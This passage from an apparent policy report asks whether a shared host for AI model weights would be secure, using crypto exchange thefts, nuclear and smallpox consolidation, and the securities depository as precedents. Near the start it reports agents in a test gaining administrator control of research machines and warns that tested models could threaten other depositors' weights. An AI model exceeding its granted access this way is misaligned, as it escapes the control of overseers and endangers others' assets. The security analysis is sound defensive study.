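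Irregular's errors look like a common fault, because the same kind of mistake affected three competing developers. But separate hosts that all hired Irregular could have had the same problem, just as they would share the flaws of any software they all bought. Developers that want the protection of separate hosts would also need different contractors, which would cost more and might mean hiring some with less experience.

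Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records. If a shared host gives depositors a record of what happens to their models, the host's staff shouldn't be able to edit that record.

Irregular's incidents also suggest that a model under test could threaten other depositors' weights, a danger that RAND's list of attackers doesn't cover. A research host would sometimes run models with their safeguards off, and those models would already be inside the building that holds the other depositors' weights. In a similar case on 19 July, agents in an OpenAI test gained administrator control of a group of machines in the company's own research environment. A host would need to guard each depositor's weights against the other depositors' models as well as against thieves.

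### Outsiders using Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its new model Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 technology companies because it worried that hackers could misuse it. Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the release, and had used it regularly since, though not for hacking. In statements to Bloomberg and AFP, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026; Citizen Digital, *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model*, 2026). The company said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the vendor's environment, according to The Next Web.

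One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, according to Bloomberg, as relayed by Fortune (2026). The group also used information about Anthropic's practices that other hackers had taken earlier from Mercor, a start-up involved in AI training. If so, a leak at one supplier helped outsiders get in through another. A shared host would be exposed to leaks from its own suppliers and from every depositor's suppliers.

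The group was able to use Mythos, but there is no report that it copied the weights, so Anthropic could still shut off its access.

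## Cryptocurrency exchanges that hold many owners' keys

Cryptocurrency exchanges have had enough known break-ins for researchers to look for patterns, while clouds and AI companies have had too few for anyone to calculate a rate. In practice a bitcoin belongs to whoever knows its private key, a long secret number that authorises a transfer. Many owners leave their coins with an exchange, a company where people buy and sell cryptocurrency. The exchange keeps the keys and shows each customer a balance. *Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure* (Moore, Christin and Szurdi, 2016) cites a survey in which 73% of exchanges kept control of their customers' keys. A copied key works as well as the original, because the network checks only whether the number is right. In 2012 thieves found backups of the keys at an exchange called Bitfloor and took about 24,000 bitcoins, then worth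 $250,000.

### Whether busier exchanges lose more

*Beware the Middleman* (Moore and Christin, 2013) comes closest to directly measuring the size of the prize against the capacity to defend it. Moore and Christin collected trading records for 40 Bitcoin exchanges up to January 2013 and searched forums and a Bitcoin wiki for reports of closures and thefts. Eighteen of the exchanges had closed. Hackers or other criminals had breached nine of the 40, and five of those nine had closed.

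They first used a survival model, which estimates how the risk of closing depends on an exchange's features and can include exchanges that are still open. Each doubling of daily trading volume was associated with a 16% lower risk of closing. Exchanges that had suffered a breach had more than twice the risk of closing, but there were so few cases that this could have been chance.

A second model related volume and age to the odds of a breach (the chance of a breach divided by the chance of no breach). Each doubling of volume multiplied the odds by about 1.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 2.85. For an exchange open for a year, the model gives a 20% chance of a breach at 275 bitcoins a day and 70% at 5,570. In the raw data, four of the five busiest exchanges suffered a breach, compared with five of the other 35.

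Busier exchanges earned more in fees, so they could presumably afford better security. In the contest formula, A / (A + D), the odds of a breach are attack effort (A) divided by defence (D). If both had increased in proportion as exchanges grew, the odds would have stayed the same. Taken at face value, the study suggests that attack effort grew faster than defence.

We can also use the model to estimate the effect of a merger, if we assume that a merged exchange would behave like any other exchange of its size and that a thief who gets in takes everything. In this example, five exchanges that each trade 275 bitcoins a day become one that trades 1,375.

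| Calculated from the 2013 model | Five separate exchanges | One merged exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach at each exchange | 20% | 45% |
| Chance of at least one breach | 67% | 45% |
| Expected number of the five deposits stolen | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The merged exchange has a lower chance of any theft, but expected losses more than double. At the low end of the confidence interval for the effect of volume, its chance of a breach would be about 27%, which still means higher expected losses than keeping the five apart. At the high end it would be about 74%, and the merged exchange would have both a higher chance of theft and higher expected losses.

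But nine breaches are very few for a model with two variables. One exchange, Mt. Gox, traded an average of about 43,000 bitcoins a day, more than eight times as many as the next busiest. Trading volume is only a stand-in for the coins an exchange holds. Moore and Christin averaged it over each exchange's whole life, so they couldn't separate trading before a breach from trading after it. People are more likely to notice a theft at a popular exchange, and Moore and Christin counted an unreported theft as no theft.

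The study has no measure of security spending either. A quarter of the exchanges traded fewer than 25 bitcoins a day, worth a few hundred dollars at the time, and a handful of people probably ran many of them. The way their security improved with size is therefore a poor guide to a host built to RAND's upper security levels.

### Later studies with more exchanges

Moore, Christin and Janos Szurdi later followed 80 exchanges up to March 2015. Of these, 38 closed and 25 suffered a breach. This time they compared volume, breaches and closures within each quarter. The earlier result on closures held, and each doubling of volume cut the odds of closing in that quarter by 12%. A breach multiplied those odds by about 13.

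The finding that busier exchanges suffer more breaches did not get the same support. Moore and colleagues didn't rerun that model, but they reported a correlation of only 0.06 between trading volume and a breach in the same quarter, which they treated as no correlation. Volumes varied so widely that an effect as strong as the one in the 2013 study should have shown up clearly.

A change of definition may explain part of the difference. The later study also counted coins lost through computer errors, stolen by the exchange's own operators or confiscated by the authorities, and these losses aren't necessarily more common at rich targets. The new definition also excluded Bitcoin Market, one of the four busiest victims in the first study, because it had lost money when PayPal froze its accounts. That one case made up a ninth of the first study's evidence, so the original estimate can't be very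 secure.

The largest study, Mukherjee and Moore's *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)*, covers 822 exchanges that operated between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 327 closed and 32 had a recorded breach. The study found only a weak link between a breach and closure. It doesn't include trading volume, so it can't show whether busier exchanges suffer more breaches.

The evidence that a bigger prize outweighs better defences is therefore weak. The overall breach rate is better supported. Moore and colleagues recorded breaches in 27 of 547 exchange-quarters (one exchange operating for one quarter), which is about 5% a quarter, or roughly 18% a year. These breaches include accidents and fraud as well as hacking, and they happened when many exchanges were new and badly run.

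Ordinary security features didn't reliably prevent breaches. In 15 of the 20 cases where Moore and colleagues could compare the dates, the exchange already offered two-factor login when it was breached. But two-factor login mainly protects customers' accounts, and a thief who copies the exchange's own keys doesn't need a customer's password.

### Mt. Gox

Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that handled more than 70% of all Bitcoin trading at its peak, survived a hack in June 2011. In the 2013 survival model, it had about half the baseline risk of closing, but it closed 13 months after the data ended.

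When Mt. Gox, once the dominant Bitcoin exchange, filed for bankruptcy in February 2014, it said that about 850,000 bitcoins, then worth nearly half a billion dollars, were missing. It later found about 200,000 of them in an old wallet. US prosecutors have since alleged that hackers got into its server in September 2011 and took coins for more than two years. If so, Mt. Gox failed to stop the thieves before it lost most of its customers' coins, even though the Bitcoin network publishes every transfer.

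Mt. Gox's customers couldn't see how well it guarded their coins. They had good reason to think it would last, since it had more business than any other exchange, but its popularity only made the loss larger. Developers choosing a shared host would need to inspect its security themselves, because they could infer little about it from the number of other depositors.

### Bybit and approvals that share one weak point

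Bybit, based in Dubai, was a much larger company with stronger controls. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from it in one operation, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Published figures range from $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion, probably because sources priced the coins differently. The FBI quickly blamed North Korea, according to Fortune (2025). The FBI found that the hackers got in through the laptop of a software developer at an outside platform that Bybit used, and stole the developer's credentials (Fortune, 2026).

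Bybit required several people to approve a large transfer, so a thief who corrupted or fooled only one of them should have failed. But they all used the outside platform's software to see what they were approving. The hackers altered the software to show a routine transfer while the approvers authorised one that gave the hackers control of the coins.

Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of fooling any one approver, and three must approve a transfer. If each approver checks the transfer independently, the thief has a one-in-a-million chance of fooling all three. If they all rely on the same screen, and the thief has a 1% chance of altering it, the chance of theft is at least 1% no matter how many approvers there are.

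RAND recommends that several people approve each new copy of a model's weights. At a shared host, those people might all check requests through one management system. A thief who controlled that system could make an export of any developer's weights to an outside machine look like a routine backup. At least one approver would need to check the request on a separate device that runs different software and shows exactly what is about to be moved and where.

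Outside suppliers were a weak point again in September 2026, when the exchange Bitget lost about $387 million. Thieves used a flaw in an outside security product to make unauthorised transfers from Bitget's hot wallets, which are kept online for everyday payments, according to iProUP's *El mercado cripto sufrió más de 100 ataques en 3 meses* (2026). The security firm Hacken, cited by iProUP, blamed 77% of that quarter's losses on outside suppliers, development tools and companies' failure to install security fixes in time.

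### How much of the loss comes from a few thefts

Thieves took more than $3.41 billion in cryptocurrency between January and early December 2025, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis. The theft from Bybit accounted for about 44% of this, as reported in The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025). The three largest hacks made up 69% of losses from services, which include exchanges and other platforms but not personal wallets. Some reports, including Fortune's, applied the 69% to all stolen funds, but the three largest hacks come to about 55% of all theft if everything outside personal wallets counts as a service.

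Losses in the first half of 2026 were similarly concentrated. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) recorded 207 hacks. The median loss was about $219,000, but the average was $4.7 million because a few thefts were so large. The security firm Blockaid counted slightly more incidents and higher total losses for the same months, according to Unchained (2026).

| Period | Who counted | Total stolen | Share taken in the largest thefts |
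|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, to early December | Chainalysis | $3.41 billion | 44% in one |
| January to June 2026 | TRM Labs | $972 million | 59% in two |
| January to June 2026 | Blockaid | About $1.1 billion | 64% in four |
| July to September 2026 | Hacken | $1.18 billion | About 80% in four |

The two largest thefts TRM Labs counted were from Drift and KelpDAO. Both are decentralised finance (DeFi) protocols, which use software to handle trades or loans. They are not exchanges like those Moore and Christin studied, but each held many people's money in one place. Attacks on the systems, passwords and keys that control funds made up 15% of the hacks TRM Labs counted but 76% of the losses.

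North Korea's record supports the argument that a state will save its best operations for the biggest targets. The security firm CrowdStrike says North Korean hackers took $2.02 billion in 2025, about 59% of the Chainalysis total. Chainalysis found that the hackers were concentrating on fewer attacks with larger payouts, according to The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025* (2025). TRM Labs attributes about 66% of losses in the first half of 2026 to North Korea, nearly all of it from attacks on Drift and KelpDAO.

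### Owners who keep their own keys

People who keep their own keys avoid losing everything when an exchange fails, but thieves rob them too. Thefts from personal wallets came to $713 million in 2025, about 20% of all cryptocurrency theft, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto Crime Escalates* (2025). The 158,000 incidents affected at least 80,000 victims, who lost at most about $9,000 each on average. In 2024, personal wallet thefts came to $1.5 billion, or 44% of the total. The share fell partly because of the Bybit theft, without which it would have been 37% in 2025, according to Asia Times.

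Services lost around $2.7 billion in 2025, or 79% of everything stolen. If they held less than 79% of all cryptocurrency, as they probably did, a dollar left with a service was more likely to be stolen than a dollar in a personal wallet. But these totals don't show which way of keeping coins is safer, because the reports don't include how much each group held, and thefts from individuals are harder to count.

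Keeping keys apart doesn't remove shared faults either, because separate owners may use the same product. Coldcard sells a device for owners who want to hold their own keys. A flaw present in its software since 2021 made some keys easier to guess, and thieves used it to reconstruct them. Hacken linked the flaw to $115 million in losses in the third quarter of 2026.

Criminals also use violence to rob individual owners. They took more than $30 million from cryptocurrency holders in the first half of 2026, after a record $58 million in 2025, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). France became the centre of these attacks after leaked tax records gave criminals more names. Although the coins were in separate places, a central record helped criminals find their owners. Separate research hosts would be similarly vulnerable if one organisation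 kept a list of all their administrators and security arrangements.

### How stolen coins differ from stolen weights

Exchanges have a harder job than a research host in two ways. A Bitcoin private key is only 32 bytes long, so limiting outgoing data can't stop someone from copying it, though it could slow the theft of a large model. Exchanges also have to send coins to strangers all day, while a research host would have very few legitimate reasons to send weights anywhere, so it could treat every attempted export as an emergency.

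Pooling coins also raises the value of the target more reliably than pooling models does. The thousandth stolen bitcoin is worth about as much as the first, although a large haul is harder to launder. But a second stolen model may be worth much less than the first, unless the thief wants every model.

A thief can spend stolen coins at once, but investigators can sometimes trace them on the public ledger, and an exchange that recognises them can freeze them. Stolen weights are harder to turn into money because running a frontier model takes expensive computers, which a state or large company would have but a small criminal group might not. A thief with a private data centre can use the model without leaving any public record.

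Cryptocurrency losses can also sometimes be reversed. When thieves took $120 million from Tectonic, a lending service, the operators of its network rewound 114 minutes of transactions and recovered about $111 million. Across all the thefts Hacken counted that quarter, thieves returned or operators reversed $387 million, and companies covered another $410 million from their own funds. About a third of the losses were neither recovered nor covered. Bitget promised to repay its customers, and in 2016 the exchange Bitfinex spread a $68 million loss among all its users. Nobody can reverse a theft of model weights in this way, or spread the loss of secrecy among the other developers who store weights in the facility.

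Firms can publish quarterly figures for cryptocurrency theft because stolen coins go missing from the accounts. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so a research host could go ten years without a known theft and still not be sure that nobody had copied the weights.

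## Weapons uranium and smallpox virus moved to fewer sites

Cryptocurrency exchanges came to hold many people's coins because customers found it convenient, but two public programmes gathered dangerous materials deliberately, to make them safer. The US Energy Department moved plutonium and weapons-grade uranium out of some of its laboratories in the 2000s. Decades earlier, the World Health Organization (WHO) had persuaded most laboratories that held the smallpox virus to give it up. In both cases, safety then depended more on the remaining sites.

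### Emptying the weapons laboratories

The US sorts nuclear material into categories by how much protection it needs. Larger amounts of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the two materials used in bombs, fall into the top two categories. According to the Energy Department's Office of Inspector General, Congress told the department in 2006 to consolidate this material as far as practicable and remove it from the weapons laboratories by March 2012. The department's nuclear weapons agency (NNSA, 2008) said there was "too much nuclear weapons material stored at too many different sites".

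The Sandia laboratory in New Mexico had given up its top-category material by February 2008, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Most sensitive nuclear material removed from Sandia* (2008). Lawrence Livermore in California did the same in September 2012, six months after the legal deadline but two years ahead of NNSA's original plan. NNSA also emptied individual buildings at sites that kept their material, including Beta-4 at Y-12, a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

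| Place | Top-category material gone by | Published saving |
|---|---|---|
| Sandia | February 2008 | None seems to be public |
| Lawrence Livermore | September 2012 | About $40 million a year |
| Beta-4 building at Y-12 | October 2006 | $17 million in upgrades, plus a forecast $137 million in security costs from 2006 to 2018 |

The Livermore figure comes from an NNSA statement reprinted in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA completes removal of high security special nuclear material from LLNL*. The Beta-4 figures come from NNSA (2006). The forecast for Beta-4 equals about $11 million a year for one building.

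These savings were possible because security rules are much lighter below the top two categories, so Livermore could guard the small amount of material it kept for research far less heavily.

Livermore's material went to Los Alamos, Y-12, Idaho National Laboratory, the Savannah River Site and the Nevada National Security Site, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Livermore Completes De-Inventorying Effort* (2014). NNSA's statement doesn't mention any extra cost at these sites. The extra cost may have been small if they already had the guards and buildings, since much of the cost of a secure site doesn't depend on how much it holds. But Los Alamos is one of the weapons laboratories that Congress wanted emptied, and NNSA had planned to leave material there until 2022.

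Livermore had also been poorly run. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that Energy Department inspectors had found significant weaknesses in its security. The laboratory had to correct 54 deficiencies, which GAO blamed on weak self-assessment and too little federal oversight. Moving the material away from a site with known faults was therefore a benefit even if the receiving sites were not especially good.

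### The uranium building at Y-12

Most of Y-12's highly enriched uranium used to sit in five older buildings above ground. In 2006 the Los Angeles Times' *Post-9/11 Security Standards Not Being Met at Uranium Facility* reported that the Energy Department had given itself more time to meet its newer security rules there. The fear was that terrorists who got in could build a crude nuclear bomb on site within minutes. Y-12 admitted it didn't meet the rules but said its guards could stop such an attack.

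The department responded by building a new store, the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility. The first cost estimate was $97 million. By 2006 the estimate had passed $500 million, according to *US Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2006), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO and the Inspector General had both criticised the above-ground design for reasons of cost and security. NS Energy put the final cost at $549 million, more than five times the first estimate. Anyone forecasting savings from a shared host should probably allow for a similar error.

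The building measures about 300 feet by 475 and has floors, walls and a roof of reinforced concrete. It stands on 30 feet of concrete fixed to bedrock. Y-12 National Security Complex's *Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility* lists what it should withstand:

- flooding from the collapse of two nearby storage tanks
- lightning
- a magnitude 7.7 earthquake centred 280 miles away
- tornado gusts of 200 miles an hour
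- an impact greater than that of a general aviation aircraft, a class that consists mostly of small private planes

In 2009, the Y-12 National Security Complex called the building "truly a fortress" and compared its corner towers to those of medieval forts. NS Energy made a much stronger claim, reporting that the building could survive being hit by a commercial aircraft.

### Three activists at the wall

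In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through three fences and reached the building's outer wall. Oak Ridge Today (2012) named them as Megan Rice, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed. Rice was an 82-year-old nun. The three defaced the wall and beat on it with a hammer, but they did not get inside, so they reached no uranium.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) reports that guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but nobody went promptly to look. An officer inside the building checked the fences with a movable camera. Site rules prohibited this, partly because an intruder can watch where such a camera is pointing. The camera showed the activists, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Officers who heard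 the hammering assumed it was maintenance work, which they said often happened at night without warning.

The first officer to arrive stayed in the patrol car to take a phone call. He told investigators that he noticed the activists only when they walked up to the car and surrendered. He didn't draw his weapon, and he let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived.

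A fixed camera covering the place where the activists came in had been out of service for about six months. Another device, which the Inspector General doesn't identify, would probably have detected them as soon as they entered the fenced zone, but one of its features wasn't working. Nobody knew how long that feature had been broken, because routine tests only checked that the device was sending a signal.

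Y-12 had classed its cameras as "security significant", while Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, classed its cameras as "critical". The department required staff to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours but allowed less important repairs to wait. When equipment failed at Y-12, managers relied on sending an officer to check what had set off the alarm. A senior NNSA official thought that doing this too often, on top of many false alarms, might have made the guards complacent.

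Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year, five times the $30 million annual cost of a 100-person SL4 team at the salaries assumed earlier. But one contractor maintained the cameras and alarms while another supplied the guards, and they had different priorities. An $85 million programme to install better equipment weakened security for a time, because it took maintenance workers away from repairs and the backlog grew. Before finishing the new building in 2008, NNSA had also dropped a planned barrier around it. Some officials told the Inspector General that this was to save money, and one said the building was strong enough without the barrier.

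Before the break-in, NNSA rated Y-12 highly on the basis of quarterly reports that relied on the contractors' assessments of themselves. Federal officials saw a daily list of broken equipment, but they believed that under NNSA's new system of contractor governance they couldn't order repairs as long as a substitute measure was in place. Two months before the break-in, a department review found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it examined only the alarm system, which did go off during the break-in.

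### What Y-12 changed

Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within a day and started repairs. One repaired camera failed again within days. The site added fortifications around the building and reduced false alarms. NNSA put the guards under the same contractor as the equipment. A plan to cut 70 guard-force jobs was dropped. POGO's *Break-In Reveals Ineptitude at Nuke Facility, Probe Finds* cites a report that the guard force replaced at least three managers.

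During a follow-up inspection soon afterwards, an inspector noticed a written test in the patrol vehicle of the guard-force official escorting him. Some of the guards were due to take that test the next day. Officials stopped the testing and rewrote the test, according to a second report by the DOE Office of Inspector General. In 2004 the Inspector General had found that two guards saw computer simulations of a performance test before taking it, and had heard of similar behaviour at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s. A research host that hires professional attackers to test its defences should make sure that its own security managers don't know when the attackers are coming.

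Y-12 spent more than $50 million upgrading its physical security but still had no complete method for making its security and access systems work together, according to an Inspector General's report quoted in POGO's *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*. POGO says the overhaul resulted from the break-in. It isn't clear how much of the $50 million belonged to the $85 million programme already under way.

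The break-in is much better evidence about the outer defences than about whether a thief could have stolen uranium. Fences, cameras, alarms and guards all failed on the same night. But the activists came to protest and carried hand tools, and even armed thieves would still have had to get through a thick concrete wall with guards behind it. RAND asks for several independent layers at its higher security levels. Y-12's layers looked independent on a site plan, but they all relied on the same maintenance staff and on the same guards, who were tired of responding to alarms.

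Y-12's failure weakens the claim that pooled money reliably buys a better defence, but it doesn't show that spreading the uranium across more sites, each with less money, would have been safer. Livermore had a smaller stock, and it also had weak self-assessment and thin oversight. Less than two months after the break-in at Y-12, NNSA announced that Livermore's stock had been removed, and Y-12 was one of the sites that had received some of it.

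### Smallpox in two laboratories

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). Vaccination had stopped its natural spread by the late 1970s, but dozens of laboratories still stored the virus, variola. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. By then a laboratory was the only likely source of a new outbreak, and the danger would grow as countries stopped vaccinating. WHO pressed laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over.

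Two authorised collections of smallpox virus remain, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other at VECTOR, a state research centre near Novosibirsk in Russia. A single collection would have been easier to watch, but it is hard to imagine either the United States or Russia giving up its stock while the other kept one. Rival developers might be just as unwilling to agree on a single host for their model weights.

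Researchers may work with live variola only in the high-containment laboratories at these two places, and only with WHO's permission. Other laboratories may not hold more than 20% of the virus's genetic material, and nobody may try to make live virus from it. *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that WHO's advisers assessed ten continuing projects in 2018. The arrangement is quite close to what a research host would do, since the scientists go to the material and never take it away. But ten projects are far easier to supervise than hundreds of researchers changing their code every day.

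Independent experts chosen by WHO inspect both sites. In 2007, the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, ordered inspections every two years and asked WHO to publish the reports with sensitive details removed. The visits usually follow the annual shutdown, when staff have decontaminated the laboratory and inspectors can enter areas that are normally hard to reach. The 2019 inspections used a European standard covering 16 aspects of laboratory safety and security.

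WHO has not always kept to the two-year interval between inspections. Its *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, or to CDC between May 2019 and May 2022. The pandemic probably explains most of this. Inspections of a research host could have similar gaps, perhaps when its staff were also stretched.

The United States left WHO in January 2026. In a March letter published by the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026), twenty senators asked the government whether it still accepted WHO's authority to inspect the American smallpox stock. They also worried that Russia might stop complying. WHO's inspectors still visited Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May. They found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for a plan to address weaker points, according to WHO (2026). The arrangement has survived the withdrawal so far, but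 it depends on each government continuing to let inspectors in. Developers could strengthen their position by writing inspection rights into their contracts with the host, along with the right to remove their weights if the host refuses inspection.

### Whether to destroy what is left

WHO first planned to destroy both collections in 1993, according to Grant's *WHO punts on smallpox*. The World Health Assembly confirmed in 1996, 1999 and 2011 that it wanted them destroyed eventually, but each time it left the virus where it was.

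Supporters of destruction argue that scientists already have the virus's full genetic sequence and that factories can make vaccines without the virus. Asher reports that a 2010 review for WHO found no essential public health purpose in keeping the stocks. Opponents want live virus for testing new treatments and worry that someone else may have an undeclared stock. In 2018 most of WHO's advisers thought that new vaccines no longer required live virus beyond the studies they had already approved. They were divided about diagnostic tests, and most thought that antiviral drugs still required it. Tecovirimat had become the first approved smallpox drug that July, and the advisers wanted a second that worked differently.

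Technology has weakened the case for destroying the last two collections of smallpox virus. Researchers reported to WHO in 2016 that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from scratch. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say scientists can now recreate live smallpox virus from published sequences. Destroying the collections would remove two places where an accident or theft could happen, but it would no longer guarantee that nobody could obtain the virus.

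In the latest official decision, in 2024, the World Health Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for research. It plans to review the question in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) added a practical reason to keep the virus: the related mpox virus had shown resistance to the drug tecovirimat in rare cases of long treatment.

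### The vials in the storeroom

In mid-2014, workers found vials from the 1950s in a US government storeroom in Maryland. WHO counted 16 that were labelled variola, the smallpox virus, or might contain it. CDC found the virus in six, and all six could still infect people. The vials had remained through the eradication campaign and the closing of the other collections, even though the US was one of the two countries officially entrusted with the virus. One of the strains was new to science. CDC sequenced the samples and then destroyed them in front of WHO witnesses.

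These vials were not on anyone's list, and WHO could count only the stocks that laboratories knew they had. As far as is known, nobody had hidden the vials.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 laboratories each have a 1% chance a year of letting the virus escape or losing it to a thief, so the expected number of incidents is 0.40 a year. WHO then moves all known stocks to two strong sites with a 0.2% chance each, which lowers the expected number to 0.004. But one in twenty of the other 38 laboratories has a forgotten vial that no inspector will check, and each of those laboratories still has a 1% chance of an incident. That adds 0.019, for a total of 0.023. Consolidation has still cut the risk by 94%, but more than four fifths of the remaining risk comes from the forgotten vials.

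The 1% figure for a forgotten vial may be too high, because thieves don't know where it is either, or too low, because no one is guarding it.

### Counting copies of weights

Both programmes improved safety almost entirely by removing all the dangerous material from some sites. A shared research host would not clear any site of weights, because the developers would keep their own copies. In the smallpox example, opening a third strong laboratory while the other 40 carried on as before would have raised the risk slightly. Neither programme is therefore evidence for the usual proposal for a shared host.

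The uranium and smallpox precedents would support pooling in one case. A developer that has stopped selling an old model could give the host a copy and delete all of its own. If several developers did this, fewer places would hold retired models, and researchers could still study them. Thieves would want these models less than new ones. The models' value would probably keep falling as newer ones overtook them, whereas smallpox has become more dangerous over time because so few people are now vaccinated.

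The developer would have to be sure that its other copies were gone, which is harder for weights than for uranium or smallpox. Moving uranium out of Livermore leaves no copy behind, and staff can weigh any uranium that remains. Growing smallpox virus takes a laboratory and some skill. An engineer can copy weights with one command, and cloud services that sell the model may hold backups that the developer doesn't control.

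Weights are easier to find than vials, because a frontier model takes up so much storage space that a network search of the kind RAND advises has a good chance of finding it. But an intruder who gets into the network can use the same search, and it won't find a drive that somebody unplugged and put in a cupboard.

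## The central depository that rival stockbrokers built against theft and paperwork

The best historical precedent for competitors sharing one vault is the Depository Trust Company (DTC). Wall Street's brokers and banks set it up themselves in 1973 to store their share certificates, whereas governments and the WHO drove the uranium and smallpox programmes. The DTC's users eventually came to own it.

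### Certificates carried by hand

In the 1960s a share certificate was a sheet of paper proving that someone owned stock in a company. According to *Certificates and Computers* (Wells, 2000), an owner who sold stock had to get the signed and notarised certificate to the buyer, who sent it to the company's transfer agent, usually a large bank. The agent recorded the new owner and issued a new certificate. Few certificates covered more than 100 shares, so a sale of 500 shares usually meant five certificates.

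One certificate could pass through as many as 100 pairs of hands, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Securities Depositories Go Way Back* (1999), which is DTC's own account of its history. (The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets.)

Trading on the New York Stock Exchange rose from 5 million shares a day in 1965 to 12 million in 1968, and the brokers' clerks couldn't keep up. By December 1968 brokers had missed the deadline on $4.12 billion of deliveries. In May 1968 Lehman Brothers discovered that it held $473 million in securities whose owners it couldn't identify, and owed customers another $219 million in securities it couldn't find. Lehman sorted out all but $7 million by the end of the year, but a firm with that many securities unaccounted for can't easily tell whether a missing certificate was stolen or misfiled.

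US Attorney General Mitchell (1970) told New York bond dealers that gangs used bribes, threats or debts to loan sharks to recruit people inside brokerages. One witness told a Senate subcommittee that his group could order the securities it wanted and get them within 24 hours, according to Time's *The Securities Snatchers* (1973).

Criminals sometimes used stolen certificates instead of selling them. At hearings recorded in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Organized Crime* (1973), an investigator described swindlers who listed stolen or counterfeit certificates as assets in company accounts. Others used the certificates as security for loans, and too many bankers accepted them without checking.

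The SEC (1971) told Congress of "stolen securities of tremendous magnitude", but estimates of the amount differ enormously. Mitchell said that banks and brokers had lost $45 million in securities to theft or carelessness in the first nine months of 1969. His figure is the most specific, though brokers with chaotic records may have missed many thefts. Markets Media says organised crime is believed to have stolen more than $400 million, but gives no source. In 1973 the chairman of a firm that tracked missing securities put the "illegitimate paper" in circulation at $50 billion, but that probably includes counterfeits, and his firm stood to benefit from a large number.

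### One vault and a shared ledger

The New York Stock Exchange and three banks had tested a remedy in 1961. In their pilot, 31 firms transferred 14 million shares by changing ledger entries instead of moving paper. The exchange then built a permanent version, the Central Certificate Service, which began limited operations in June 1968.

Brokers sent the service the certificates they held for customers, and the service registered them in its own name and locked them in a vault. If one broker sold 100 Ford shares to another, the service took 100 off the first broker's account and added 100 to the second's. It also collected the dividends and passed them to the brokers, who passed them to their customers.

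Early computer trouble stopped the service from accepting new deposits between March and August 1969. Many state laws also tied ownership to holding a certificate, and changing them took years. Even so, brokers had 464 million shares on deposit by the end of 1969.

The large banks, which held certificates for pension funds and other big investors, were harder to persuade. *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation*, a history by DTC's present parent company, quotes William Jaenike, who later ran DTC, recalling that the banks wouldn't deposit anything "unless we have a voice on the board of directors and the management". The organisers therefore planned a company that its users would own, and DTC took over the exchange's service in May 1973.

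Once paper certificates stopped moving, there was less reason to print them. In 1982 DTC began handling bonds that had no certificates for investors, and by the end of the decade these bonds made up a quarter of new long-term municipal debt. Most paper certificates in the US have since disappeared, according to DTCC's *Wading Through the Paper Crisis*.

### Why stealing became harder

Time magazine blamed most thefts on the practice of passing certificates from hand to hand, often by messenger. In 1971 the managers of the Central Certificate Service estimated that the service had cut the number of certificates brokers handled by 75%.

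As an invented example, suppose each person who handles a certificate has a one-in-a-million chance of stealing it. A certificate handled by 100 people then has about a one-in-10,000 chance of being stolen. Companies listed on the exchange had to issue an estimated 100 million new certificates in 1968, so thieves would take about 10,000 a year. Cutting handling by 75% would reduce that to 2,500, plus any that the vault's own staff stole.

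A certificate stolen from the vault would have the depository's name on it. To sell it, the thief would have to forge a transfer, and the company's transfer agent could refuse to record the new owner. A national register of lost and stolen certificates, which opened in 1977, strengthened this defence. Banks and brokers must report missing certificates to the register and check it when they receive a certificate worth more than $10,000. If the number matches a report, the certificate isn't eligible for transfer. According to a 2004 SEC audit, institutions checked about 4.7 million certificates in 2003 and found 172,200 that had been reported lost, stolen, missing or counterfeit.

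When shares exist only in the ledger, a thief has no paper certificates to steal. He has to get someone to enter a false transfer, which leaves a record of the account that received the shares, and the operator may be able to reverse the transfer.

The ledger then has to be right, because an error in it can affect every firm that relies on it. Steven Davidoff Solomon, a law professor, argued that DTCC "sometimes can't keep pace" with who holds which shares, especially when investors betting on a fall in the price have borrowed many of them. InvestmentNews' *A case of disappearing shares* (2017) reports his example, the $1.2 billion buyout of the food company Dole in 2013, which involved a bookkeeping problem and not theft.

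### How much credit the depository deserves

No consistent record of thefts seems to cover the years both before and after the depository opened, and several other changes happened around the same time.

| Change | Date | Likely effect on theft |
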